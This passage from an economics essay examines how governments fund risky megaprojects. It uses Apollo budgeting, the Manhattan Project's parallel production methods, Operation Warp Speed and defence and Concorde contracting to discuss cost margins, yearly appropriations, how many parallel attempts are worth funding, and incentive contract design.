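A margin of this kind reduces the risk that Congress will stop funding a project because it goes over budget. If NASA had promised a landing for $12 billion and then found, with the work half done, that it needed $20 billion, Congress might have abandoned a project that it would have approved at $20 billion. But a large estimate may deter legislators from approving a good project at the start. It can also weaken the pressure to economise, since managers have no overrun to explain until they have used up the margin.

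The estimate also did not give Webb a fund to draw on. He tried to commit the president and Congress to supporting Apollo for the long term, without much success, so he still had to ask for money every year. In November 1962, a year and a half into the programme, he found out how little the margin helped with a sudden shortage. Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, wanted to ask Congress for an extra $400 million to cover unforeseen costs. Webb refused because he thought the request might damage support in Congress. Holmes then proposed taking the money from NASA's other programmes, including science, and Webb refused that too.

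*Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history, describes how the dispute reached the White House. Webb told Kennedy that he would not take responsibility for a programme that put the landing above everything else, and that the extra money could wait for the next budget. Kennedy accepted this. Lack of funds was already hampering the work, so Webb was in effect accepting some risk of delay to keep the goodwill of Congress, which would vote on the next request.

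### A new decision every year

A legislature that votes money one year at a time can stop paying if a project is failing. Suppose a programme costs $100 million a year for four years and has an even chance of producing something worth $600 million. A government that commits the whole $400 million at the start will lose $100 million on average. Suppose instead that the first year's work shows whether the idea will succeed, and the legislature stops if it won't. The government always pays the first $100 million but pays the other $300 million only half the time. Its average cost falls to $250 million, and the average loss becomes an average profit of $50 million.

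But legislators also stop good projects, because they lose interest or want the money for something else. Suppose each of the three later votes has a one in ten chance of cancelling a programme that is going well. A promising programme then survives to the end only 73 per cent of the time, and the $50 million average profit becomes a loss of about $3 million. Yearly votes are good for taxpayers only if the legislature responds mostly to news about the project.

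Webb tried to reduce the chance that Apollo would be cancelled for reasons unrelated to engineering. He spent its money in ways that built a powerful group of supporters. In 1964 he lobbied for President Johnson's civil rights bill, partly as a favour, and then used Johnson's gratitude to win backing for NASA. After Kennedy's assassination he sometimes presented the landing as a tribute to the dead president. Congress also helped by voting some of the money without a time limit, so NASA could carry unused funds into the next year.

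Apollo's funding faced its hardest test in 1963. In March Webb asked for $5.7 billion, 54 per cent more than the previous year's request. Former President Eisenhower repeated that Apollo was not worth the taxes. Philip Abelson, the editor of the journal *Science*, argued that unmanned probes could collect more and better data for about 1 per cent of the cost. Warren Weaver of the Sloan Foundation, a charity that funds research, listed what else $30 billion would buy. His list included a 10 per cent pay rise for every American teacher for ten years, $10 million for each of 200 small colleges, and complete universities for 53 poorer countries. The full list left $100 million unspent. Weaver thought $30 billion was "undoubtedly an underestimate" of Apollo's final cost, but the total was $25.8 billion.

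Apollo's defenders replied that cancelling it would not necessarily free money for colleges or teachers, because Congress would have to vote for that spending separately. They were probably right about Congress, but this does not answer Weaver's point that the country could have chosen differently. The ten scientists who testified to the Senate's space committee that June disagreed about most things but tended to think the deadline encouraged waste. After months of debate, Congress cut the request by $612 million and passed the remaining $5.1 billion by large majorities.

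That was a decision to continue, made early and in public by people who had heard the case against it. *A new accounting for Apollo*, published in The Space Review, lists NASA's obligations (the sums it had contracted to pay) for each financial year, which then ended on 30 June. Adding them up gives the amount at risk at each stage.

| By 30 June | Committed so far | Share of final total | Progress |
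|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | $3.2 billion | 13% | Congress debating the programme's value |
| 1966 | $12.9 billion | 50% | No crew had flown in an Apollo spacecraft |
| 1968 | $19.3 billion | 75% | Still none; the first flew that October |
| 1969 | $21.8 billion | 84% | First landing three weeks away |
| 1970 | $23.7 billion | 92% | Two landings made |

NASA had committed three-quarters of the money before any astronaut went up in an Apollo spacecraft. Congress could have ended the programme at any of its yearly funding votes, but each year cancelling would have saved taxpayers less. As the remaining cost shrank, voting to continue became easier to justify. In the summer of 1968 the rest of the programme was expected to cost about $6.5 billion. A legislator who thought the landings were worth $7 billion, far less than their full cost, would have been right to oppose the programme at the start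 but vote to finish it in 1968.

NASA's total budget rose tenfold, from $500 million in 1960 to $5.2 billion in 1965, when it took 5.3 per cent of federal spending. Apollo's annual obligations then fell from almost $3.4 billion in the 1967 financial year to $1.9 billion in 1970 and $180 million in 1973. NASA had planned ten landings but cancelled the last three in 1970. By then it had already beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, and further landings could not serve that goal.

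Cancelling three Apollo flights cannot have saved very much. After June 1970 NASA committed another $2.1 billion and flew four more missions, about $500 million each. At that rate the cancelled flights would have added $1.5 billion, about 6 per cent of what Apollo cost, and the saving was probably smaller because NASA had already paid for much of the hardware. In its budget request for the 1974 financial year, quoted by The Planetary Society, NASA stated that Apollo had met its planned objectives and that further "funding is not required".

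## Paying for several methods at once

A legislature that votes on funding each year can stop paying for a failing method, but the country may still need what the method was meant to produce. In 1942 the leaders of the Manhattan Project could not tell which of their methods would work, so they paid for several at once. Economists call this parallel development. It lowers the technical risk that taxpayers end up with nothing, but they pay for more factories than a successful project needs.

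### Five ways to make the explosive

Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves identically in chemical reactions but weighs about 1 per cent more, so a factory has to separate the two by weight. Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas against a barrier with millions of tiny holes per square inch. The lighter molecules get through slightly more often, so a long chain of barriers makes the gas steadily richer in uranium-235. The electromagnetic method sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the lighter atoms more sharply into a separate container. A centrifuge spins the gas and draws off the lighter molecules near the centre.

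Plutonium offered a way to avoid this problem. Inside a nuclear reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and eventually becomes plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element. The reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. The two candidates were graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. With three ways of separating uranium and two kinds of reactor, the project had five routes to a bomb.

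Conant, who had put the cost of all five methods at $500 million, opposed choosing early. The methods looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays might separate them by six months or a year. He wrote to Bush that anyone who discarded one might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). The experts' favourites kept changing. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) reports that they rated gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge highest in December 1941. Within a year they had dropped the centrifuge, because Westinghouse's test machines vibrated so badly that parts kept failing.

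In November 1942 the project's leaders decided to take gaseous diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the graphite reactor straight to full scale, without pilot plants. They kept heavy water as a reserve. A review led by Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer, then doubted that the electromagnetic method could ever make a useful amount of uranium. Conant defended the method, arguing that the diffusion plant would produce nothing until all of it was running, while the electromagnetic plant might produce enough for a bomb in 1944. The compromise was the small electromagnetic plant to which Bush's report allotted $10 million.

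Nobody knew how big any of the plants should be. In October 1942 Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate of the material needed for one bomb was. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 per cent, but they said within a factor of ten. Groves later compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, sets out what each site had cost by the end of 1945:

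| Site | Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Gaseous diffusion | $512 million |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Electromagnetic separation | $478 million |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Thermal diffusion, added in 1944 | $16 million |
| Hanford, Washington State | Reactors and plutonium extraction | $390 million |
| Four heavy water plants | Reserve moderator | $27 million |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Bomb design | $74 million |

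The method that Lewis's committee doubted cost almost as much as the one it preferred. The graphite reactors worked, so the project never used heavy water on a large scale during the war. Keeping heavy water in reserve added about 7 per cent to the cost of Hanford. K-25 was a much bigger gamble, since construction and equipment took $458 million of its $512 million. If the barriers had never worked, nearly all of that money would have been lost.

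### Rivals that became a production line

By early 1944 both uranium plants were in trouble. Groves had shut down Y-12's first ring of magnets in December because rust and sediment in the cooling oil had short-circuited the coils. At K-25, builders were putting up a half-mile-long plant although nobody could yet make a reliable barrier for it. Los Alamos had warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated, and Groves had doubled the size of Y-12 in response.

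That spring Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, drew Groves's attention to liquid thermal diffusion, a method the project had passed over. Philip Abelson, who as editor of *Science* would later attack the cost of Apollo, was working on it for the Navy. He put a uranium compound between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter uranium drifted towards the hot surface and rose. Bush and Conant had concluded in 1942 that the method would take too long to make a major contribution to the bomb.

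Oppenheimer proposed using thermal diffusion only to enrich uranium slightly, then sending the product to Y-12, the electromagnetic plant. The same magnets collect about twice as much uranium-235 in a day if the uranium fed into the separator contains twice as much of it. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of Abelson's plant, heated by steam from K-25's power station. The resulting plant, S-50, cost less than 1 per cent of the project's total. By April 1945 the managers had settled on the best sequence, in which uranium went through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, and finally electromagnetic separation.

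Chemists also studied four ways of extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the engineers chose one based on bismuth phosphate over one based on lanthanum fluoride. A pilot plant at Oak Ridge then showed that bismuth phosphate did not suit the later step of concentrating the plutonium, while lanthanum fluoride did, so Hanford used both.

Lenfle concludes from these episodes that parallel development is worth more than a count of winners would suggest, because plants that had each disappointed separately could succeed together. Most earlier writing treats parallel development as a race, in which a manager backs several methods and picks the winner. The Manhattan Project's leaders did that until the summer of 1944, and it brought them close to failure. They recovered by combining methods, adding one they had rejected, and moving people from one approach to another.

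The argument is persuasive for uranium, where every process took in uranium and turned out richer uranium. Lenfle thinks this let the managers link the plants without modifying production, but Gosling reports that engineers had to redesign and refit many of Y-12's tanks to handle the material from K-25. Other technologies would be even harder to combine, and most projects lack the nearly unlimited money that let Groves keep every method going until he needed it.

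After Japan surrendered, Groves closed S-50 and put the first stage of Y-12 on standby. By then K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, worked well enough to replace both, although the British, who had championed the method, had given up on it in 1944.

### Two bomb designs

Los Alamos also worked on two types of bomb at once. In a gun bomb, a conventional explosive fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. In an implosion bomb, explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium crush it. The gun was the more familiar technology, so the laboratory put most of its effort into a plutonium gun and assigned a small group to implosion as a backup.

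The first samples of plutonium came from a particle accelerator in California. In April 1944 Los Alamos received plutonium from the Oak Ridge reactor, and its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in the accelerator samples. In a gun, two pieces of this plutonium would start reacting and melt before they met. The project abandoned the plutonium gun in July. It could now make plutonium but had no proven way to explode it. A gun would still work with uranium, but the project had far too little of it. Within two weeks Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion. He arranged the change so that, if the measurements proved wrong, the staff could return to the gun within the next month and lose no more time than that.

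Plutonium fueled the test device and the Nagasaki bomb, while the three uranium plants, which cost just over $1 billion, supplied the Hiroshima bomb. Had anyone known in 1942 that implosion would work, the project could have skipped those plants and saved more than half its cost. But when Groves reported to General Marshall in August 1944, he could promise the uranium gun with more confidence than the implosion bomb.

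### How many attempts are worth buying

The bomb became a standard example for economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. One of them, Richard Nelson, wrote *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), which recommends parallel projects when the technical advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

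A simple version of the theory assumes that each attempt succeeds with probability p, that the attempts are independent, and that one success is enough. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An extra attempt matters only if every other attempt fails and the extra one works. If a success is worth V, the k-th attempt therefore adds

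V · p · (1 − p)^(k−1)

and is worth buying as long as this exceeds its cost. Suppose success is worth $5 billion, each attempt costs $400 million, and p is 0.3.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one works | Value added by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $1,500 million |
| 2 | 51% | $1,050 million |
| 3 | 66% | $735 million |
| 4 | 76% | $515 million |
| 5 | 83% | $360 million |

The government should fund four attempts, because the fourth is worth more than its $400 million cost and a fifth would not be. Four attempts cost $1.6 billion and have a 24 per cent chance of all failing, but on average they leave the government $2.2 billion better off, compared with $1.1 billion for a single attempt.

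Doubling the value of success to $10 billion raises the best number only from four to six, so a rough idea of V is often good enough. Scherer's models support more attempts as each becomes less likely to succeed. In the example, the best number likewise rises from three when p is 0.5 to five when it is 0.2. But when p is 0.07, even the first attempt adds only $350 million, less than it costs, and the government should buy none.

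### Attempts that fail together

Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions. Suppose there is a one in four chance of some obstacle that would defeat every attempt. Each attempt still has a 30 per cent chance overall, which means 40 per cent if the obstacle is absent. The chance of at least one success is now

0.75 × (1 − 0.6^k)

Four attempts give a 65 per cent chance of success instead of 76, and the fourth adds only $324 million in value, so the government should stop at three. No number of attempts can raise the chance of success above 75 per cent.

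Some of the Manhattan Project's risks were common to all its production methods. The warning that a bomb needed three times as much material affected every plant. If physicists had been wrong that a fast chain reaction could produce a large explosion, all five methods would have been useless. Choosing methods that depend on different things therefore matters as much as choosing many. A second supersonic airliner would have done little to reduce Concorde's demand risk, because both aircraft would have needed the same airlines to buy them.

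### Early tests

Parallel development becomes cheaper if the government can abandon weak attempts early. Suppose the first $100 million of each attempt pays for a test that shows for certain whether it will work, and the remaining $300 million is spent only on finishing one that works. It is then worth testing eight approaches, which raises the chance of success to 94 per cent and cuts average spending from $1.6 billion to about $1.1 billion.

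Real tests are less reliable. The early plutonium sample from the accelerator misled the designers because it differed from what a reactor would make. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, a simulation study, found that when such surprises are possible and a team cannot test under realistic conditions, adjusting its approach by trial and error works better than running several approaches and picking the best.

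Managers also need figures for cost and probability. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969) studied actual projects in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* and concluded that managers could collect the economic data for such decisions, and that ignoring the data was expensive. This advice would have helped Groves less, because his scientists could estimate the material needed for a bomb only to within a factor of ten.

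### The price of waiting

If there is no hurry, the government can try one method at a time and stop when one works. In the $400 million example, four attempts in sequence have the same 76 per cent chance of success, but average spending drops to about $1 billion because the later attempts are often unnecessary. If each attempt takes two years, however, the sequence takes five years on average and may take eight.

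Nelson illustrated the choice in 1961 with an imaginary fighter aircraft, an example Scherer retells. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40 per cent chance that the design proves good and needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60 per cent chance that it proves poor and needs $100 million and 50 months.

| Plan | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
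| Two together | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three together | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes together is cheaper and quicker than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three together is best. Scherer added the last row, which covers building prototypes in turn, an option Nelson had left out. It is the cheapest plan of all, and it is better than building two together if a month of delay costs less than about $500,000.

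Scherer later calculated that a manager who splits the attempts into two rounds, and skips the second if the first succeeds, does substantially better than one who runs them all at once. Third and fourth rounds add little. The case for waiting is stronger when lessons from one attempt can improve the next.

In October 1942 Groves told the bomb programme's scientists that if one method was good and another looked promising, they should build both, because time mattered more than money. Nelson himself thought that a government with plenty of time should do more background research before starting development.

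### Vaccines in 2020

In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop vaccines against COVID-19. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, though vaccine development usually takes ten years or more. Officials backed six candidates, two of each of three types, in case one company's product or a whole type of vaccine did not work.

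The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines used messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. AstraZeneca and Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, put the instructions inside a harmless virus. The Novavax and Sanofi-GSK vaccines contained the protein itself. Only this last type had a record in licensed vaccines, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

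Companies normally build up production after they have good trial results. Under Warp Speed they began large-scale manufacturing during the trials, partly at the government's expense, so taxpayers stood to lose the cost of factories and doses if a vaccine failed. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing the vaccines. Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) gives the orders and the position on 1 March 2021:

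| Maker | Type | Doses ordered | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | Messenger RNA | 300 million | Authorised |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | 300 million | Authorised |
| Janssen | Harmless virus | 100 million | Authorised |
| AstraZeneca | Harmless virus | 300 million | Final trials |
| Novavax | Protein | 100 million | Final trials |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | 100 million | Early trials |

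Every vaccine except Janssen's needed two doses, so the orders would have covered about 650 million people, roughly twice the population of the United States. Novavax's vaccine did not receive US authorisation until July 2022, and the vaccines from AstraZeneca and from Sanofi and GSK never did. Another government agency had helped fund a seventh candidate, from Merck and the research organisation IAVI, but Merck dropped it in January 2021 because it gave too little protection.

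The two messenger RNA vaccines were authorised in December 2020, after trials found each about 95 per cent effective. If officials had backed only the proven type of vaccine, they would have waited much longer, as Conant might have predicted. However, Warp Speed missed its production goal, and companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021.

The duplication looks cheap compared with the damage the pandemic was doing. If each candidate had a 30 per cent chance of success and cost a sixth of the $13 billion, the sixth candidate was worth funding as long as a vaccine was worth more than about $43 billion. That March, Congress had provided over $2 trillion in emergency aid in a single law. The calculation overstates the cost of each attempt, since the $13 billion also paid for doses and distribution, but it assumes that each candidate's chance of success was independent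 of the others'. All six vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the same protein on the surface of the virus, so if that had been the wrong target, all six would probably have failed.

The government paid Moderna, Janssen and Sanofi to develop their vaccines, but it only ordered doses from Pfizer. Pfizer kept much of the technical risk, while the order removed its demand risk. The programme's success therefore does not show that the government had to pay for development. A government can encourage parallel attempts by ordering the product without funding the research, provided the firms can afford to fail.

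### Why firms buy less duplication

A firm counts only the part of V that it can collect. In the $5 billion example, suppose a success would earn the firm $1.5 billion and the rest would go to customers and imitators. With a 30 per cent chance of success, the firm's first attempt is worth $450 million, just above the cost, and a second is worth $315 million. The firm therefore makes only one attempt, although four would be worthwhile for the public. Scherer adds that a race to be first may bring private effort closer to the best level, because several firms each try their own method. But a firm that expects many rivals may decide not to enter.

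The size of the possible loss also matters. Four attempts cost $1.6 billion before there is anything to sell, and in the example there is a 24 per cent chance of losing all of it. A state can spread that loss over millions of taxpayers, but the same loss could bankrupt a company. Two vaccine makers told GAO that firms usually run their trials in sequence partly to limit this risk, since the later trials cost the most and the results of each trial help firms decide whether to run the next.

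Firms do pay to try many alternatives when each attempt is cheap. Thomas Edison is said to have tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp. In 1934 DuPont made 81 related compounds in the search that led to nylon and chose only five for further experiments. DuPont also built Hanford, where a single attempt cost $390 million, but the government paid for it.

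## Contracts that make the government pay for rising costs

DuPont built Hanford under a contract that protected its shareholders from the cost of failure. Governments use three basic types of contract for such work, and they differ in who pays when it costs more than expected. Suppose a firm and a government agree on an expected cost of $100 million to develop a machine and a fee of $8 million for the firm, but the work costs $130 million.

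A firm might agree to do a job for an estimated $100 million plus an $8 million fee, and the job might end up costing $130 million. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government pays the whole cost and the fee, $138 million in all. Under an incentive contract, the firm bears part of the overrun. If its share is 20 per cent, it gives up $6 million of its fee and keeps $2 million, so the government pays $132 million. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays the agreed $108 million and the firm loses $22 million.

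One formula covers all three:

fee = target fee + s · (target cost − actual cost)

Here s is the share of each dollar of overrun or saving that falls to the firm.

| Contract | s | Fee if the work costs $70 million | Fee if it costs $130 million | Government pays at $130 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost plus fixed fee | 0 | $8 million | $8 million | $138 million |
| Incentive | 0.2 | $14 million | $2 million | $132 million |
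| Fixed price | 1 | $38 million | −$22 million | $108 million |

A larger s gives the firm more reason to save money. Suppose it could cut the cost by $10 million by moving its best engineers from commercial work, where they earn it $3 million. The saving exceeds the lost earnings, but the firm collects only s times the $10 million, which is nothing with a fixed fee and $2 million with the incentive contract. It therefore leaves the engineers where they are in both cases, and would move them only if s were above 0.3.

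A larger s also puts more risk on the firm. If the work is equally likely to cost $70 million or $130 million, the firm's profit swings up or down by $30 million under a fixed price, but by only $6 million when s is 0.2. In the approximation behind the Arrow–Lind theorem, the premium for a gamble grows with the square of its size, so a firm that wanted an extra $5 million to carry the whole swing would want only $200,000 to carry a fifth of it. Taxpayers would want almost nothing to carry the rest. The more the cost of the work depends on luck rather than on how well the firm manages it, the lower s should be.

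### DuPont's one-dollar fee

On 31 October 1942 Groves told DuPont's officials that no other company could make plutonium, and that the outcome of the war might depend on their accepting the job. According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a US Department of Energy history, they hesitated because a nuclear chain reaction went far beyond anything the company had done and the project would take technical staff it was already short of.

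DuPont sent engineers to Chicago to review the research. On 10 November its executives told Groves that they thought the odds of production in 1945 were poor and that they had found no positive assurance of success. They also suggested that the government compare plutonium with other ways of making a bomb before committing itself. Three DuPont employees then joined the review led by Warren Lewis, which doubted the electromagnetic method. Groves sent the company a letter of intent on 1 December. After the review the government asked again, and on 21 December DuPont signed a letter contract, a short agreement that lets work begin before the parties have settled the full terms.

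The government agreed to pay all of DuPont's costs and a fixed fee of one dollar. Any profit would go back to the government, which would also own every patent from the work. In return, the government indemnified the company against any losses or liabilities.

DuPont's management had turned down a profit. The company had supplied 40 per cent of the smokeless powder the Allies used in the First World War, and critics later called it a "merchant of death". Its president, Walter Carpenter, wanted to avoid new accusations of war profiteering and wanted the company to have no part in atomic weapons after the war.

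In September 1943, shortly before the formal contract, DuPont set out its reservations in the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, a long statement that the government and the University of Chicago also approved. Scientists had so far made about four millionths of a pound of plutonium, and the plant was meant to produce about a pound a day. Each reactor would have some 1,500 tubes of uranium, and the failure of as few as 15 in the wrong places might stop it. Radioactivity could then make repairs impossible for months. Radioactive by-products might also "poison" the reaction.

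DuPont recorded its "extreme reluctance" and offered its cost figures as "rough estimates only". It understood that cost was secondary to speed, certainty of production and safety. It gave no assurance that it could build the plant, and the university would not guarantee the process. The company argued that, because some of the dangers were impossible to measure, its resources "cannot justly be placed in jeopardy". The government accepted responsibility for harm to workers and neighbours, though this kind of indemnity protects the company more than the people it injures.

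In the formula, s was zero and the target fee was a dollar, so DuPont had no financial reason to control costs, though it did have its reputation and the war to think of. The lack of pressure to economise helped in at least one case. In September 1944 a by-product poisoned the first Hanford reactor, a risk raised in the memorandum. DuPont's engineers had built in about 500 more tubes than the physicists' design called for, and filling them with uranium got the reaction going again. A firm working for a fixed price would have had a motive to leave out the extra tubes to save money. It is hard to judge whether Hanford cost more than it should have, because nobody had built another plant to compare it with.

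DuPont was already asking Groves to find a replacement in September 1945. Robert Patterson, by then Secretary of War, pleaded with Carpenter to stay, but the company agreed to run the plant only until 31 October 1946. In 1950 it agreed to consider building new plutonium reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. DuPont's president, Crawford Greenewalt, first insisted on a letter from President Truman confirming that the work mattered to national security.

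### Insurance against failure

Arrow described a cost-plus contract as a fixed-price contract plus insurance against rising costs. The government provides the insurance because it can bear the risk and the firm can't or won't. The government can then hire the firm that is best at the work, even if another firm is better able to survive a loss.

Paying for a contractor's rising costs can weaken its incentive to control them, just as fire insurance can make owners careless. Arrow thought that insuring a firm against failing to develop a new product "would surely very greatly weaken the incentives to succeed". Insurers often respond by covering only part of a loss, and incentive contracts do the same. Arrow regarded this as a compromise that gives up some efficiency and some protection.

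He did not think cost-plus contracts were hopeless. A firm that performs badly may lose the next contract, and the firm is selling its best judgement, as a doctor or lawyer does, rather than a particular result. Paying only for results would put a great deal of risk on inventors, who have few ways of passing it on.

Charles Hitch, Arrow's colleague at RAND, was more worried. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, he recalled how the Army Air Corps had bought aircraft before the Second World War. It announced a competition, and firms built prototypes with their own money. The winner received a production contract, and the others lost what they had spent. By 1960 firms were competing with drawings and promises, and the government usually reimbursed even the cost of the drawings. Firms tended to promise too much, and officials tended to choose the most optimistic proposal before any of the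 aircraft had flown.

But a new aircraft or missile by then cost between $500 million and $2 billion to develop, more than any aircraft company could risk. Hitch had no practical alternative to cost-plus contracts, and he thought it pointless to denounce them without one.

The economists Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer studied American weapons programmes in the early 1960s and found their efficiency unsatisfactory. Scherer reported that contractors hoarded engineers and skilled workers they did not need for the current job, because a large staff helped them win the next one. Contractors also kept work in-house that specialist suppliers could have done more cheaply.

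Oliver Williamson (1967), in *The Economics of Defense Contracting*, showed why a fixed fee encourages a firm to hire extra engineers. Each one costs the firm almost nothing today, because the government reimburses the salary, and may bring in business later. If the firm's share of costs, s, were 0.2, it would pay 20 cents of each dollar of that salary.

Arrow had hoped that the prospect of future contracts would discipline firms, but Williamson thought this was a weak check. On a long project with changing specifications, a contractor can blame an overrun on wages, new technology or revised requirements, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. In 1964 the Air Force negotiated 95 per cent of its new contracts for complete weapons without competitive bidding, arguing that some firms were more capable than others. For a firm in that market, a large engineering staff was probably worth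 more than a record of keeping costs down.

Scherer found that government officials held back from pressing for savings because they thought contractors on good terms with them might work faster and better. Williamson suspected that uncertainty suited both sides because it gave each an excuse when costs rose.

### Apollo's move to incentive fees

NASA also began with fixed fees. North American Aviation, which built the command and service modules that carried the crew to lunar orbit and back, started work on a letter contract. NASA approved the full contract in August 1963. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the spacecraft, the price was $934.4 million, including a fixed fee of $50 million. The contract covered 11 full-size models, 15 test vehicles and 11 spacecraft ready to fly. Deliveries were already late, and NASA sent two senior managers to California to find out why.

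The fee was $50 million, about 6 per cent of the estimated cost, and would have stayed the same if the cost had doubled. If the contractor had instead borne a fifth of any overrun (s = 0.2), an overrun of $250 million would have wiped out the fee. According to NASA, an amendment in September 1964 raised the contract's value to more than $1.4 billion. Part of that increase paid for extra spacecraft, so not all of it was overrun.

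Spending by Grumman, which built the lunar module, rose from $135 million in the 1964 financial year to an estimated $350 million for 1966. NASA's managers in Houston thought the company was falling short on technical problems, subcontracting, cost and schedule. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, they decided that a contract with rewards and penalties would push Grumman to improve. The idea of using such contracts came from talks between NASA and the Defense Department in 1962. North American's contract changed to an incentive fee on 21 January 1966.

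It is hard to tell whether the change saved money. It came as designs were settling and factories were repeating earlier work, which should have made costs easier to control under any contract. North American's problems also went beyond its fee. The part of a January 1968 Senate committee report that NASA has published describes schedule, cost and performance problems on both the spacecraft and the second stage of the Saturn V rocket. Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, had led a detailed review of the company's management and made many recommendations. Any later improvement might be due as much to his review as to the new fee.

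Some of the new fees rewarded speed. A GAO review of NASA's incentive contracts at the end of the 1960s listed what contractors had earned for reaching milestones early on two stages of the Saturn rocket. A firm that pays overtime to meet a date may earn such a fee and also raise the government's bill. With Kennedy's deadline approaching, NASA may have been happy to pay more for speed.

The Defense Department tried the same change on a larger scale. Between 1961 and 1965 it cut cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts from 38 per cent of its awards to 9.5 per cent. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told the president that every dollar moved to another kind of contract saved at least ten cents. Williamson noticed that the reported saving was almost exactly 10 per cent three years running, and that the department gave no details of the calculation.

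His more basic objection was that the type of contract affects the target as well as the cost. Suppose a job will cost $120 million under any contract. With a fixed fee of $8 million, the firm and the Air Force may both accept a target of $100 million, which helps the firm win the work and the Air Force get its budget. The books will then show a $20 million overrun. With s at 0.2, that target would cost the firm half its fee, so it holds out for $125 million. The books now show a $5 million saving, and the fee rises to $9 million. The government pays $129 million instead of $128 million, even though the new contract appears to have saved money.

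Williamson did not show that this had happened throughout the Pentagon, and he argued that only careful statistical work could distinguish lower costs from higher targets. He proposed dividing a weapon system into smaller, separate contracts instead of buying it whole from one firm. Smaller contracts would be easier to price, and a firm could afford to lose money on one of them.

Later evidence on award fees, which depend on officials' judgement of a firm's performance, is discouraging. In 2005 GAO reported that the Defense Department had paid billions of dollars in award and incentive fees regardless of how its programmes turned out. NASA's inspector general (NASA OIG) lists that report in an audit of NASA's own award fees. GAO's *NASA Procurement*, which covered NASA's ten largest award-fee contracts in the early 2000s, found that some fees depended on matters such as programme planning,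 although NASA's guidance favoured judging results.

### Concorde's "rather mild" incentives

In March 1966, a little over three years after Britain signed the Concorde treaty, Fred Mulley, the Minister of Aviation, said that the British Aircraft Corporation had a new contract to develop and build the prototypes. He said discussions had begun on gradually adding incentives (Hansard, 1966). The government introduced some in 1968.

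Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines how departments spend public money, reviewed Concorde year after year. Its chairman in 1969 was John Boyd-Carpenter, who had worried about the aircraft's rising cost when he was a Treasury minister in 1964. He told the Commons that there were "serious defects" in the control of spending (Hansard, 1969). The estimate had risen from £500 million to £730 million since 1966 without Parliament being kept informed. Another member said the Treasury had known of large increases for seven or eight months.

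The committee gave its fullest account in 1973, and its acting chairman, Edmund Dell, summarised it for the House (Hansard, 1973). Officials themselves called the 1968 incentives "rather mild". Dell said they had proved of little value because nobody could estimate the cost of particular parts of the project, so nobody could set a sensible target. The Treasury replied that they were the strongest incentives practicable at the time, and the committee did not dispute this.

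Officials thought fixed prices were possible for perhaps half the remaining work. Even these prices would not be fixed in the ordinary sense, because the manufacturers would not accept the risk of the remaining technical uncertainties. The estimates also kept changing. At the end of 1972, the British and French governments seemed to have £268 million of development left to pay for. Six months later, after they had spent another £28 million, the estimate of what remained had risen to £335 million.

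The department said its control over costs was limited. Once engineers from both countries agreed that the aircraft needed a change to meet its specification, the government could pay for the change or cancel Concorde. Beyond that, it could check that the price was reasonable and that it paid only for approved work. Sir Richard Thompson, who had taken part in the inquiry, said it was hard to persuade the public that a prototype seat needed £350,000 of development.

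The Concorde treaty gave officials less reason to be strict about costs. Britain and France shared the spending equally, so if British officials saved a pound at a British factory, France got half the benefit.

Production contracts had the same fault. The committee found that the companies' risks were limited but the government's were unlimited once it authorised production, so the companies could profit from aircraft that lost the government money. Ministers kept the profit targets secret, arguing that publishing them would weaken their bargaining position. Dell replied that the government had too little control over costs to expect secrecy to save much.

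### Pricing work that nobody has done

The usual defence of these contracts is that nobody can fix a price for work that has never been done. Nelson (1962), in his introduction to *The Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity*, reported that Andrew Marshall and William Meckling had studied military development and found the ability to predict its cost, performance and duration "sorely limited". A firm asked to quote a fixed price for such work can refuse, add a large margin or risk its own survival, which some firms later did unsuccessfully.

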